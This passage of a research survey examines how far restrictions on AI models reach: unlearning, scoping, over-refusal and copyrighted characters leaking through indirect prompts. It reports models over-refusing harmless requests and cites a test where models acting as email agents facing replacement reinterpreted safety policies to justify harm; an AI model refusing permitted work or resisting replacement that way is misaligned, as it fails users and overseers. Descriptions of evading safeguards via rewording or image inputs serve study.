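SHIFT lowered the score for how well pictures matched "Snoopy" by 13.6 points when the prompt used the name and by 7.5 to 8.8 points when it used an alias. Most of that gap arises because the unmodified generator's pictures already matched "Snoopy" less well when the prompt used an alias. With SHIFT, the alias scores ended within three points of the score for the name.

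The alias scores come from a single seed, which is enough to show that the aliases were affected but not to rank them. In the main experiment, the name's score with SHIFT had a standard deviation of 1.52 across nine seeds. The smallest fall for an alias is about five of those standard deviations, but the gap between 17.01 and 14.15 is less than two. The comparison with the name is also slightly uneven, because the name's scores match the nine-seed averages.

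Calculating residual access from these scores would also require a baseline score from comparable pictures without Snoopy, which is unlikely to be zero. SHIFT changed the alias pictures heavily, about as much as the pictures for the name, so some of the fall may come from general damage. But it hardly affected ordinary dogs (24.70 before, 24.36 after), so it wasn't simply suppressing dogs.

Testing only one target is a bigger limitation than using only one seed. Snoopy is famous and looks distinctive, and all three aliases identify him by his creator, his owner or his comic strip rather than his appearance. The result may not hold for a less famous character, or for a request for "a white cartoon dog with black ears asleep on a red kennel".

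The experiment also can't show which of the first two views is right. "The Peanuts dog" probably has an embedding close to that of "Snoopy", so a restriction tied to the name's embedding could cover it too. SHIFT uses the name's embedding to set its steering strength in step 2, so a description with low similarity to the name would get weak steering even if the generator's later layers represented Snoopy clearly.

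Konovalova and colleagues also compared named and unnamed requests for a much broader target, a category of unsuitable images. Detections fell by 90.2% for the 72 prompts that named the category in some form and by 73.2% for the 4,631 that didn't, leaving residual access of about 0.10 and 0.27. To calculate these reductions, they had to estimate how the detections without SHIFT were split between the two groups. The restriction clearly affected prompts that didn't name the category, but less strongly than those that did.

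### What models can report about their own training

If training on examples creates or strengthens a representation of what they have in common, the model might be able to describe that common feature. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, call this ability *behavioural self-awareness*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 500 multiple-choice questions, each answered with the riskier option, and kept words such as "risk" out of the data. When they asked the model to describe its attitude to risk in one word, it answered "bold" 54% of the time, "aggressive" 23% and "reckless" 20%. A model trained on the cautious options always answered "cautious".

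In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained to get the user to say a secret word, such as "ring", without using the word itself. After training on conversations about things like jewellery and Saturn, it could report the word. This supports the second view quite well, because the model had picked up the concept from indirect mentions alone.

This support is limited because the models learned to produce a behavior rather than withhold one. A restriction on Mario also has to be conditional, applying to Mario but not to other plumbers. The closest match in the study is a model that behaves differently only when the input contains a certain trigger. Such models could sometimes report that they had a trigger, but they couldn't give an example of one. By analogy, a restricted model might report that there is something it won't draw but be unable to identify it as Mario.

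There may also be a simpler explanation for the self-reports. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) finds that this kind of fine-tuning seems to teach the model a steering vector. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, could reproduce nearly all of the self-reports by adding one vector to the activations. A vector that pushes everything towards boldness would change the model's choices and its self-description together, and the model wouldn't have to recognize anything. It would also fit an odd result from Betley and colleagues, whose risk-seeking model tended to describe the user's friend Lucy as risk-seeking too. (The problem almost disappeared when they added examples of other people making ordinary choices.)

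Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the vectors are specific to their subject. The vectors for risky choices and for writing insecure code were nearly at right angles, and neither worked well in place of the other. So even if a model can describe one restriction accurately, we shouldn't expect it to describe another.

### What the view predicts

The first two views differ most clearly when a request is worded very differently from the target's name but the model still identifies the target. Such a request should produce the target if the restriction is tied to the name, whereas a restriction on the concept should still prevent it.

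The second view predicts that leaks will occur mostly on requests that barely activate the target's representation, and that they will become rarer as models get better at recognizing concepts. Supplying the target's name to a system that was given only a description should also reduce leaks.

To test this, researchers need to measure recognition separately from the leak. They could ask the model who a description refers to, but this can underestimate recognition. Cárdenas Piepereit's small models sometimes failed to name an object but still picked out its description from four options. Reading the target's direction in the activations avoids that problem. For unlearning, researchers would have to measure recognition before applying the restriction, because a model that has successfully unlearned Mario shouldn't recognize him afterwards.

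The second view also predicts that leaks will be rare when the model does recognize the target. The evidence on this prediction is less favourable, although it concerns harmful requests in general and not restrictions on a single target. Zhao and colleagues found that models comply with some requests they represent as harmful. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues that, similarly, models represent the harmfulness of requests in languages with little training data but don't act on it. Wang et al. (2025), in *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that refusal directions transfer between languages, so these failures aren't simply due to refusal working differently in each language.

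In such cases the model has a representation of the target and a way to decline, but the request doesn't connect them, possibly because the training examples never included a request of that kind.

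## Third view: the restriction reaches as far as its training examples

On the third view, a model declines requests that resemble the ones it was trained to decline. If every training example names Mario, the restriction covers only requests that name him. If some examples describe him or mention his games, it covers requests like those too. Leaks would then come from too little variety in the examples, rather than from methods that work through the name, as on the first view. A developer could therefore fix a leak by adding more varied examples.

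On the third view, a restriction that reaches further should also be less specific, unless its training examples mark both sides of the boundary between requests the model should decline and requests it should answer. The training data usually contain both kinds, and the model has to place the boundary somewhere between them. If a developer adds only requests to decline, the boundary will probably move outwards, and the model will also decline some similar but harmless requests.

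### The SELECT benchmark

The cleanest controlled test is SELECT, the benchmark behind the earlier results on rivers and the Nile. Vasisht and colleagues built it from YAGO 4.5, a knowledge graph (a database that links things by relations such as "is a"). They started from people, places, products, organizations and creative works, and followed the "is a" links down up to six levels. This gave them 394 concepts, which they also combined into 156 narrower ones, such as "dumping plastics in rivers". All of them are harmless. With harmful topics, a model's existing refusal training would have made the results harder to interpret.

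GPT-4o wrote 50 questions about each single concept, 20 for training and 30 for testing. Vasisht and colleagues then made a model abstain from questions about one concept at a time. Besides the generalization and specificity scores described earlier, they calculated an abstention rate, the share of questions about the concept itself that the model declines.

They compared five techniques. The first was a prompt with a plain instruction. The second was a prompt with an instruction and six worked examples, which asked the model to reason first. The third was activation steering. The fourth was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example answers, including refusals. The fifth added direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to favour one answer in each pair.

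They tried the prompts on six models and the other techniques on the four whose weights are public. The abstention rate was above 80% in 16 of the 24 combinations of technique and model. These are the averages over models, with the drops calculated before rounding:

| Technique | Example questions about descendants | Declined, on the concept | Declined, on descendants | Drop, in points | Answered, on siblings and ancestors |
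|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 0 | 74% | 51% | 23 | 85% |
| Instruction with examples | 2 | 94% | 73% | 21 | 75% |
| Activation steering | 5 | 87% | 61% | 26 | 86% |
| SFT | 20 | 87% | 79% | 7 | 69% |
| SFT, then DPO | 20 | 63% | 46% | 17 | 85% |

The average drop is 19 points. SFT has by far the smallest drop and also the lowest specificity, which is the trade-off the third view predicts.

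### What the descendant examples do to the comparison

The techniques had different examples, so the comparison doesn't establish that fine-tuning generalizes better than prompting or steering. For SFT, Vasisht and colleagues used 20 questions about the concept and 20 about its descendants, with eight refusals for each question, plus 1,600 ordinary answers to other questions. Half of the questions the model learned to decline were therefore about descendants.

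The test questions were new, but many may have been about descendants that had already appeared in training. SELECT includes at most five individual rivers, for example, and 20 training questions could easily cover all five. The model would then have to decline a new question about the Nile after learning to decline other questions about the Nile, which is much easier than declining questions about a river that never came up in training.

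The same problem affects a second result in favour of fine-tuning. On Llama 3.1 8B, prompts and steering worked less well on descendants further from the concept, dropping 20–60% between one step away and five, while fine-tuning held steady or improved. But 290 of the 394 concepts are at the bottom of the hierarchy, so a random sample of a broad concept's descendants would consist mostly of distant ones, and the fine-tuned model would have been trained on examples of them.

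The comparison changes both the technique and the examples, so we can't tell how much of the 7-point drop is due to each. To find out, researchers could fine-tune a model on 40 questions about the concept alone and see whether the drop grows to about 20 points.

The number of examples isn't the whole explanation, though. Steering used five questions about descendants and had the largest drop. DPO started from the SFT model and used the same kinds of question, but it lowered abstention overall and more than doubled the drop.

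The price of a wider reach also depends on the model. On GPT-4o, adding the six worked examples to the instruction raised generalization from 69.2% to 79.6%, while specificity hardly moved (95.3% to 94.6%). On Gemma-2 2B, the same recipe raised generalization from 6.0% to 97.6% but cut specificity from 97.9% to 23.3%, so the small model now declined most questions about neighbouring concepts. Three of the six examples showed questions to answer, and GPT-4o seems to have made much better use of them. (GPT-4o also wrote the test questions, which may have helped it.)

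Vasisht and colleagues asked the models whether each narrower concept was a kind of the broader one, such as whether the Nile is a river. Only about 35% of the generalization errors involved a relation that the model got wrong, so most leaks occurred even though the model answered correctly when asked. This weakens the second view, which attributes leaks to requests that the model doesn't recognize, but doesn't quite refute it. A model can answer correctly that the Nile is a river and still not use that fact when a user asks about cruises on the Nile.

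For combined concepts, the models after SFT declined 83% of questions about the combination and 90% of those about its descendants, and answered only 48% of those about its neighbours. A restriction on "dumping plastics in rivers" may have become a restriction on anything to do with plastics or rivers. If so, the training examples didn't show clearly that the restriction applied only when both parts were present.

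### The same method with different examples

A fairer test of the third view keeps the method fixed and changes the training data. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this for unlearning in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*. They point out that the model has to forget only a few facts, but under every wording, and has to keep everything else it knows, which nobody can list.

Their dataset, SUITE, covers four topics with 25 facts each. One topic is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and it has three kinds of question:

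- Direct questions name the topic: "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?"
- Reverse questions give the fact and ask for the topic: "Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?"
- Indirect questions leave the name out, for example by referring to "the disaster of January 1986".

Peleg and colleagues trained each method on two versions of the data. The narrow version had only direct questions to forget and questions on related topics to keep. The fuller version added reverse questions to forget and three kinds of questions to keep: questions about the shuttle's earlier flights, questions in the same form about unrelated things (such as Usain Bolt's time in the 100 metres), and questions that share a word with the topic (such as the depth of the Challenger Deep). Indirect questions appeared only in the test.

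These are the results for five existing methods on Llama-3.2 3B. A fact counts as "still known" if any wording of any question brings it out. "Kept" is the share of correct answers on everything the model should have retained:

| Method | Still known, narrow data | Still known, fuller data | Kept, narrow data | Kept, fuller data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 100% | 100% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
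| GradDiff | 16% | 4% | 23.8% | 45.2% |
| JensUn | 12% | 0% | 45.7% | 49.1% |
| NPO | 96% | 12% | 40.8% | 39.8% |
| PDU | 92% | 36% | 39.5% | 46.8% |
| RMU | 100% | 100% | 46.9% | 49.8% |

This is strong evidence that the training examples affect how far the restriction reaches. NPO left 92% of the facts accessible through reverse questions when trained on the narrow data, and none when the training data included reverse questions. With the broader data, GradDiff, JensUn and PDU also forgot more of the target facts and kept more of the other knowledge. A restriction can reach further without becoming less specific if the added examples cover both the facts to forget and the knowledge to keep.

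The narrow data included almost no examples of related questions that the model should still answer. The original model correctly answered 44% of questions about the shuttle itself, apart from the disaster. After training on the narrow data, it correctly answered at most 16% of them with any of the five methods.

The results for indirect questions suggest that the restriction also reached slightly further than its examples. With the narrow data, indirect questions revealed another 12% of the facts, beyond those that direct questions revealed, for each of GradDiff, NPO and PDU. With the fuller data, the extra share was 0%, 4% and 8% respectively, although training still included no indirect questions. These differences are very small, since 4% of 25 facts is a single fact.

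RMU is the exception and fits the first view better. It changes the model's activations at one layer instead of training it to give particular answers. After the narrow training, every capitalized "Challenger" triggered the restriction, even in a question about the letters in the word, but lowercase "challenger" did not. The fuller data barely changed RMU's performance on reverse questions (100% still known before, 96% after), so better examples evidently help only if the method can learn from them.

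Peleg and colleagues also built JensUn++, a method that trains the model to switch to a refusal even after it has begun an answer. When they used SUITE to remove all four topics from the same Llama model in turn, 3% of the facts remained accessible. Adding unfamiliar kinds of request to the test, some in French or Spanish, didn't raise that figure. So good training can extend a restriction to requests its examples never covered, contrary to a strict version of the third view.

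### Declining everything outside one job

A company may want a shopping assistant to answer questions about shopping and decline everything else. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026) call this *scoping* in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*. Scoping is a hard case for the third view because the model has to decline an almost unlimited range of requests, but the developer can supply examples of only a few.

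They trained models on 2,048 prompts to accept and 2,048 to reject, then tested them on other kinds of task. In one experiment, Mistral 7B learned to accept six kinds of language task, such as summarizing, and to reject mathematics and program execution. In another, the two groups swapped places:

| Method | Rejected, unseen tasks, after learning to reject two kinds | Rejected, unseen tasks, after learning to reject six kinds |
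|---|---|---|
| SFT | 28% | 52% |
| Circuit Breakers | 79% | 96% |
| Probe | 91% | 93% |

After SFT, the model rejected 95% of new prompts of the two kinds it had learned to reject, but only 28% of prompts of unfamiliar kinds. This is about what the third view predicts. The rise to 52% with more varied training examples also fits, but it is weak evidence by itself because the accepted tasks changed too and the results varied widely between tasks.

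Yunis and colleagues tested variety more directly by adding kinds of rejected task while keeping the model's own job the same. SFT became much stronger as the variety grew. The number of examples mattered less, and most methods worked quite well with as few as 128. A developer with a limited budget should therefore probably collect many kinds of example before many of each kind.

The other two methods are harder to explain under the third view, because they generalized much further from the same examples. Circuit Breakers trains the model to keep its activations for accepted tasks roughly the same and pushes those for rejected tasks toward right angles with their original directions, which breaks the model's ability to respond to those tasks. The probe is a small classifier that uses the unchanged model's activations to determine whether the model may answer. Both methods work on internal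 representations, as someone who holds the second view would recommend, although the probe sits outside the model and is not a learned restriction.

The wider reach of Circuit Breakers doesn't seem to have made it much less specific. The model wrongly rejected 10% and 16% of the prompts it should have accepted, compared with 1% and 0% under SFT. But a plain instruction led to the same 10% and 16% error rates, and every method in the study used that instruction. Probably the instruction caused the errors and SFT removed them. The main drawback of Circuit Breakers was that small changes in the training settings could make a large difference.

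### Over-refusal

A model can also decline a harmless request because it is worded like one the model should decline, an error called *over-refusal*. Ai2's *Broadening the scope of noncompliance* (2024) gives the example "How to break into the car detailing business?", which a model might mistake for a question about breaking into cars. For a restriction on Mario, over-refusal would mean declining to draw any plumber in overalls. Similarly, erasing one thing from an image generator can damage its pictures of similar things.

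In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted Qwen3-8B, an open model, to decline requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same election. After training on refusals alone, the model declined 85% of the manipulation requests, up from 9% before. Its refusal rate also rose from 2% to 74% on the 250 safe prompts in the XSTest benchmark, which sound alarming but are harmless.

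The remedy was again to include examples of requests the model should answer. López-Ávila and colleagues generated pairs of prompts on the same subject that differed only in what the user wanted. Training on these pairs cut wrong refusals on the harmless half of a separate set of pairs from 33% to 4%, while correct refusals on the harmful half fell only from 92% to 88%. This is a very good tradeoff, though the training sets also differed somewhat in other ways, so the pairs may not account for all of the improvement.

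The wording of the refusals matters as well. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each refusal in a safety dataset into a stock phrase ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. They then trained four models on different versions of 256 such refusals, mixed with ordinary instructions. For Llama-3.1 8B, these are the shares of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered:

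| Refusals in the training data | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|
| Stock phrase and rationale | 39% |
| Stock phrase only | 48% |
| Rationale only | 71% |
| Rationale only, always specific to the request | 80% |

Removing the stock phrase greatly reduced over-refusal. The model's compliance rate rose slightly on one of two sets of harmful requests, from 2% to 6%, and stayed at 2% on the other.

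Kim and Kim suggest that a polite stock phrase does so much damage because a model easily learns to associate a fixed opening with single words. When they replaced the phrase with "Thank you for asking!", which doesn't refuse anything, the model still answered only 44% of the harmless prompts. The repetition therefore seems to matter more than the meaning.

In another experiment, they kept the stock phrase only in refusals of requests that contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the answer rate on harmless prompts about shooting (photographs, for example) fell from 88% to 72%. The effect was less clear for some other words. The answer rate on harmless "money" prompts fell from 60% to 36% when the chosen word was "money", but it also fell to 42% when the word was "drug" or "steal".

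### Teaching reasons instead of examples

No set of examples can cover every request, so developers have tried teaching models why a restriction exists. Kim and Kim's results support this approach for a restriction's specificity, which is separate from its reach. The leading companies describe reach somewhat differently.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, contrasts giving models clear rules with cultivating good judgment. When it announced the document, Anthropic argued that models need to understand the reasons for their behaviour to generalize to new situations, though it granted that firm rules can be more predictable. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives more weight to explicit rules, partly because people can inspect and debate them. It also accepts the main premise of the third view, that training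 can never cover every case, and adds that a model may give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons.

In OpenAI's *deliberative alignment*, as *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes it, a reasoning model receives a prompt and the relevant written policies, then produces a chain of reasoning and an answer. Training then teaches a model to produce that reasoning and answer in response to the prompt. For a restriction on Mario, the model could identify him from a description and then apply the policy, even if no training example used that description. OpenAI says the technique helps but is not a complete solution.

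The clearest evidence that reasons affect how far training generalizes comes from *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), which trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different synthetic documents about how a model should behave. The first copy's documents explained a preference for certain cheeses (cream cheese over Brie, for example) by the value of affordability, and the second copy's explained it by a fondness for American culture. Both copies then had identical fine-tuning on the cheese preferences alone. Afterwards, the first copy preferred affordable things in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

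Both models were fine-tuned on the same examples, so the examples can't explain why the models generalized differently. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the values, and it wasn't enough for the two to appear together.

Li and colleagues also compared explanations with extra rules. They wrote three specifications with the same five core rules. One had only those rules, one added reasons, and one added detailed subrules to match the length of the version with reasons. In their test, the model acted as a company's email agent that learns it may be replaced and could do harm to prevent this. Both additions improved behaviour. For example, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases with only the core rules, 12% with subrules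 and 2% with reasons. The newer Qwen3-32B had much less room to improve, with rates of 6%, 2% and 0%.

Work on Claude also indicates that similarity to the training examples can't be all that determines how far training generalizes. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in situations similar to their tests. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the answers in the examples also explained the model's ethical reasoning. A much smaller dataset did equally well, even though it contained only advice to users about their own dilemmas, which was quite unlike the tests.

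However, the reasons have to be good. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

Other experiments found less generalization. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on 230,000 documents about fictional AI systems that behaved well and their reasons for not behaving badly. The training affected the model's answers to multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, but not its behaviour in more realistic conversations or agent tasks. The experiment included no later training on examples of good behaviour, and Li and colleagues also found that documents alone had far less effect than documents followed by examples. Examples can sometimes produce most of the effect. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, a follow-up with Gemini 3 Flash,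 reports that fine-tuning on example conversations instilled traits that persisted in unfamiliar situations.

All of this evidence concerns broad values and conduct, so applying it to a single character or fact is a guess. Learning the reason for a restriction might well lead a model to extend it from Mario's name to his description, but the model could also extend it too far. If a model learns to withhold Mario because Nintendo owns him, the same reason applies to Luigi, even if the developer wants to restrict only Mario.

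## Fourth view: only a check on the output restricts the output

The first three views disagree about which requests trigger a restriction. The fourth view holds that it is a mistake to base restrictions on requests at all, and that the output should be checked instead. A studio that wants Mario kept out of pictures doesn't much care what users type, and we can only guess from what they type what the picture will show.

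A current dispute shows why the picture matters more than the prompt. Axel Scheffler, who illustrated the children's book *The Gruffalo*, is considering legal action after seeing AI-generated pictures of the Gruffalo in Silicon Valley and at Oktoberfest. TechRadar's *The Gruffalo's illustrator is 'seriously considering' suing AI companies* separates the question of whether companies may train on his drawings from the question of what happens when a generator produces a recognizable version of his character. The second question arises whether or not the user typed "Gruffalo".

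### Many requests, one picture

A generator produces a picture G(p, z) from a request p and random starting noise z. Let T be the set of all pictures that show the target. The developer wants G(p, z) to be outside T for every p and z.

A rule triggered by the request depends only on p. To stop every picture in T, it has to block every request that produces one for at least one z. To avoid blocking harmless pictures, it has to allow the requests that produce them, and the same request can produce both kinds. Suppose "a cheerful plumber for a children's game" produces Mario in 30 pictures out of 100 and some other plumber in 70. Blocking the request loses the 70 harmless pictures, and allowing it lets the 30 pictures of Mario through. A check on the finished picture could block only the 30.

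The person who typed that request may not have wanted Mario. In *The (Media) Empire Strikes Back*, the law firm Sterne Kessler warns people who publish generated material that it can include copyrighted content even when their prompts don't specifically call for it.

An output check should also generalize across wordings without extra work. The invented generator from earlier drew Mario in 90 of 100 pictures when asked by name and in 60 of 100 when given a description. A check that catches nine tenths of those Marios leaves 9 and 6, whereas the erasure in that example left half of the Marios drawn from descriptions. This assumes that the check works equally well on both sets, which may not be quite true if descriptions produce less typical Marios. The check would also stop most of the lookalikes that a generator with no knowledge of Mario draws by chance.

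The target may also be easier to recognize in an output than in a request. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently recognized the subject of one request only after spelling it out in its own output.

The word "only" in this view is too strong. The argument works against name filters, refusals that a model decides on before it writes anything, and edits such as UCE that redirect a name, but not against a model that has lost the ability to draw Mario, because then no request and no noise would lead into T. ESD-u is at least an attempt at this, since it changes layers that don't read the prompt. A defender of the fourth view can reply that a generator must be able to draw plumbers, moustaches and red caps to be useful, and that a user can always ask for them together. That seems right for characters with a simple design, but less obviously right for a fact such as an invented author's date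 of birth, which nobody can assemble from its parts.

### Rewriting the prompt and steering away from the name

The most detailed study of safeguards for characters, by He et al., is now two years old. They tested 50 characters, including Mario, Elsa and Pikachu, from 18 studios and their subsidiaries on five image generators and one video generator. They assumed that whoever runs the generator can't change its weights, so all the safeguards they tried surround the model, and none is a learned restriction.

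They scored each safeguard in two ways. For DETECT, GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, judged whether each picture contained a recognizable copyrighted character:

DETECT = Σ d(C, picture for C)

where d is 1 if character C appears and 0 if not. The sum runs over the 50 characters, so DETECT goes from 0 to 50, and lower is better. A generator that returned random pictures would do very well on it, which is why they needed a second score:

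CONS = (1/50) Σ P("yes" | picture for C, "Does this figure show s(C)?")

Here s(C) is a general trait of the character, such as "cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse, and another model supplies the probability of "yes". CONS was about 0.75 when the generator Playground v2.5 received the characters' names. Replacing three letters of each name at random ruined the requests and lowered CONS to about 0.33.

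Since descriptions produced nearly as many characters on Playground as names did (about 48% against 60%), a filter that blocks only names would miss a lot. DALL·E 3, the one commercial generator in the study, had such a filter, and some of the descriptions got past it. (Misspellings were much less of a problem. With one wrong letter in each name, Playground drew only 8 of the 50.)

DALL·E also rewrote prompts. He et al. imitated this by giving GPT-4 an adapted version of DALL·E's instructions, which told it to describe a "specific different character" in about sixty words. For "Mario", one rewrite described a sturdy middle-aged man of Italian descent with a bushy moustache, a red cap, a red shirt and blue overalls. This description still fit Mario well, so the rewriting had turned a named request into an effective indirect one.

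On average, rewriting cut the number of detected characters from 30 to 14. The rewrites that failed contained an average of 0.67 of the five words that most often accompany the character's name in LAION, a large collection of captioned images, compared with 0.39 for the rewrites that worked.

The other safeguard was a negative prompt. At each step, the generator predicts the noise in the unfinished picture x once with the prompt and once with the negative prompt, and combines the two:

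ε = ε(x, negative) + g [ε(x, prompt) − ε(x, negative)]

The strength g was 3 for Playground, so the result is three times the prompt's prediction minus twice the negative prompt's. Without a negative prompt, the generator uses a blank text in its place. These are the numbers of characters detected, out of 50, averaged over three runs:

| Negative prompt | Prompt is the name | Prompt is the rewrite |
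|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 17.3 |
| The character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| The name and ten keywords | 20.7 | 4.3 |

The formula probably explains why a name on its own has so little effect in the middle column. If the prompt and the negative prompt are both "Mario", the bracket is zero, leaving only the ordinary prediction for "Mario". The generator therefore still draws him, though it no longer exaggerates him. Once GPT-4 has rewritten the prompt, the two texts differ and the bracket is no longer zero.

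Rewriting and negative prompts together cut detections from 30 to about 4, while CONS rose from 0.75 to 0.81. The same combination cut detections on the three other open image generators from between 25 and 34 to between 2 and 5. It did less well on the video generator, VideoFusion, where 11 of 28 detections remained.

The CONS result slightly overstates how well the safeguard preserves what users want. It measures whether the picture still shows, say, a cartoon mouse, but not which details the safeguard removes. A user who wanted a red cap on an original plumber could lose the cap without any effect on the score. He et al. acknowledge that their measure captures only some aspects of what users want.

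### Supplying the missing name

One of their smaller experiments matters more for the disagreement between the four views. The user's prompt described a character without naming it, and the researchers put the character's name in the negative prompt. Detections fell by slightly more than half, from 21.0 to 10.3, and CONS stayed at 0.78. When the prompt was a list of keywords, detections fell by between a quarter and a half.

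The prompts described Mario without naming him, yet steering away from "Mario" removed him from many of the pictures. The description and the name must therefore push this generator's predictions in partly the same direction, because otherwise subtracting the name's effect would not have weakened the description's.

This is good evidence for the second view, which predicted that giving the name to a system that had only a description would reduce leaks. The negative prompt "Copyrighted character" was useless, which is also consistent with that view, because the safeguard has to identify the specific character and not just detect that a request leads to a protected one.

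But recognition can't be the whole problem, because about half of the characters still appeared even though the researchers supplied the correct name every time. The generator also had no learned restriction, so the experiment shows how much a missing name weakens a safeguard around the model. It doesn't show whether the name would help a restriction in the weights as much.

A real service would have to work out the name itself. He et al. tried two ways to flag requests that lead to copyrighted characters. One asked a language model whether the text resembled any such character, and the other searched a database for similar descriptions. Both methods were right more than 90% of the time on 200 descriptions of characters and 200 ordinary prompts.

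That may be a solution for long descriptions. But the ordinary prompts in the test were unlikely to raise any copyright problem, so the test mostly left out the requests at issue in the fourth view. To keep Mario out, a recognizer would have to flag "videogame, plumber", and it would then also flag requests from many people who just want a plumber in a video game.

The study never used an output check as a safeguard; it used GPT-4V only to score finished pictures. The results therefore show how much restricted content remains after safeguards that act before the picture exists. This supports the fourth view's claim that those safeguards fall short. Its claim that a check on the picture would do better rests mainly on the argument about requests and noise.

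### Deployed generators in 2026

The generators in that study are all old, and so is GPT-4V. A newer comparison comes from VN.ai, a startup that checks generative AI for copyright violations. Фильм Про's *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий*, a Russian summary of a report that Deadline covered in October 2026, says that VN.ai tested 15 popular models. All of them produced a protected character at least once when the user had not named it. The 15 included Google's Nano Banana, ByteDance's video generator Seedance 2.5, and Midjourney v8.1, which did worst.

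So indirect requests still work at least sometimes on current commercial systems. But "at least once" is a very weak criterion. A system that leaks on 1% of indirect requests has a 63% chance of leaking at least once in 100 of them (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), so a generator that rarely leaks and one that usually does could both fail this test.

The percentages in the summary don't fill the gap, because they don't measure how often characters appear. VN.ai reports "brand safety" violations for 37% of Midjourney's text prompts, meaning that the model put a known character in an unsuitable setting, such as a violent scene. VN.ai also sells the kind of checking that its results make look necessary. Its results shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, but an independent test would be stronger evidence.

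The highest figure, 55%, is for MiniMax H3, a Chinese video generator, when the user supplied a starting image. This figure also measures brand safety, but the setting is relevant because a user can make a request with an image instead of words, which leaves a rule about names or descriptions with nothing to match. The service would need to check the input image or the output video.

A company can improve its safeguards when it has a reason to, as ByteDance did with its video generator Seedance. Version 2.0 generated videos with copyrighted characters and the likenesses of well-known actors, which led to a dispute with the Motion Picture Association, the trade body of the large American studios. According to TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026), the association says that ByteDance added new safeguards in response to its feedback. PlayGround.ru's *Seedance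 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта* reports a study in which version 2.5 blocked attempts to use studios' material, and VN.ai also found a marked improvement after the studios sent formal demands.

The improvement could have come from a filter on requests, further training, a check on the finished video or all three together. The public accounts don't distinguish these possibilities, so the improvement isn't clear evidence for any one of the four views. VN.ai found that Seedance 2.5 still produced a character without being given the name, so the safeguards do have gaps.

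### What an output check needs

An output check needs a detector that can recognize the target. This is easy for some targets. If a company wants a chatbot to stop writing "goblin", it can search the text for the word. Characters in pictures are harder to detect, and GPT-4V matched the majority of human judges on only 82.5% of the pictures that He and colleagues used to test it. Newer models probably do better, but any detector has to draw a boundary, so it has the same trade-off between generalization and specificity as a learned restriction.

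Sometimes the boundary is very fine. When He and colleagues wrote their paper, the Mickey Mouse of *Steamboat Willie* had entered the public domain, but the later version with white gloves had not. A check that only recognized Mickey Mouse, however accurately, would have blocked pictures that anyone was free to make. To apply the rule as it then stood, it would also have had to detect the gloves.

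Under the fourth view, a detector still has to recognize restricted content, but in the picture instead of the request. This helps somewhat, because a detector that examines the picture doesn't have to predict what another system will do with the request.

The second difficulty is that an output check acts late. By then the service has already paid to make the picture, and the check takes more time. In the 2024 study, Playground took 5.1 seconds to make a picture and GPT-4V took 3.8 seconds to judge it, so a check would have made the wait about three quarters longer. If a chatbot shows its text as it writes, the user may read the fact it was supposed to withhold before the check has enough text to identify it.

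A user who innocently asks for a cheerful plumber also gets a poor explanation, because the service has to tell them that a picture they can't see is a problem. The service could instead discard the picture and try again with new noise. If 30% of the pictures for a prompt show Mario, this takes about 1.4 attempts on average. If 90% do, it takes 10, and rewriting the prompt first surely takes less computation. The two approaches work well together, and OpenAI's image service, as described earlier, already checks both the request and the finished picture.

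Some checks happen even later. Midjourney has argued in court that it can't actively police its tens of millions of users and relies on notices from copyright owners, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*. In effect, the owner checks the output after the user has it, and perhaps after the public does. *Can a Copyright Risk Detector for AI-Created Media Protect Artists and Studios?* (Cheng, 2026) describes a tool for an earlier stage, sold by the startup CopySight, which studios and artists can use to find out whether media they have already generated violates copyright. Both arrangements may limit the harm from a picture, but neither stops the generator from producing it.

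The most serious objection concerns models whose weights are public. In *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) distinguish a model from the service that a company builds around it. They write that a model by itself is "an inert artifact" that only technical experts with substantial computing resources can use. Companies turn some models into their own services and release others for anyone to download, modify and deploy. An output check is part of the service, so anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without the check and can decide whether to build one.

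This affects some of the best generators. When MiniMax launched H3 on 31 July 2026, it announced that it would soon open the model's weights, as 虎嗅网's *实测MiniMax H3与Seedance 2.5视频模型* (2026) reported the next day. That comparison rated H3 about equal to Seedance 2.5, which remains closed. ByteDance can add a check to Seedance whenever a studio complains, but MiniMax could not add one to a copy of H3 on somebody else's computer, so any restriction would have to be in the weights before release.

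## Do erased images return when they are described instead of named?

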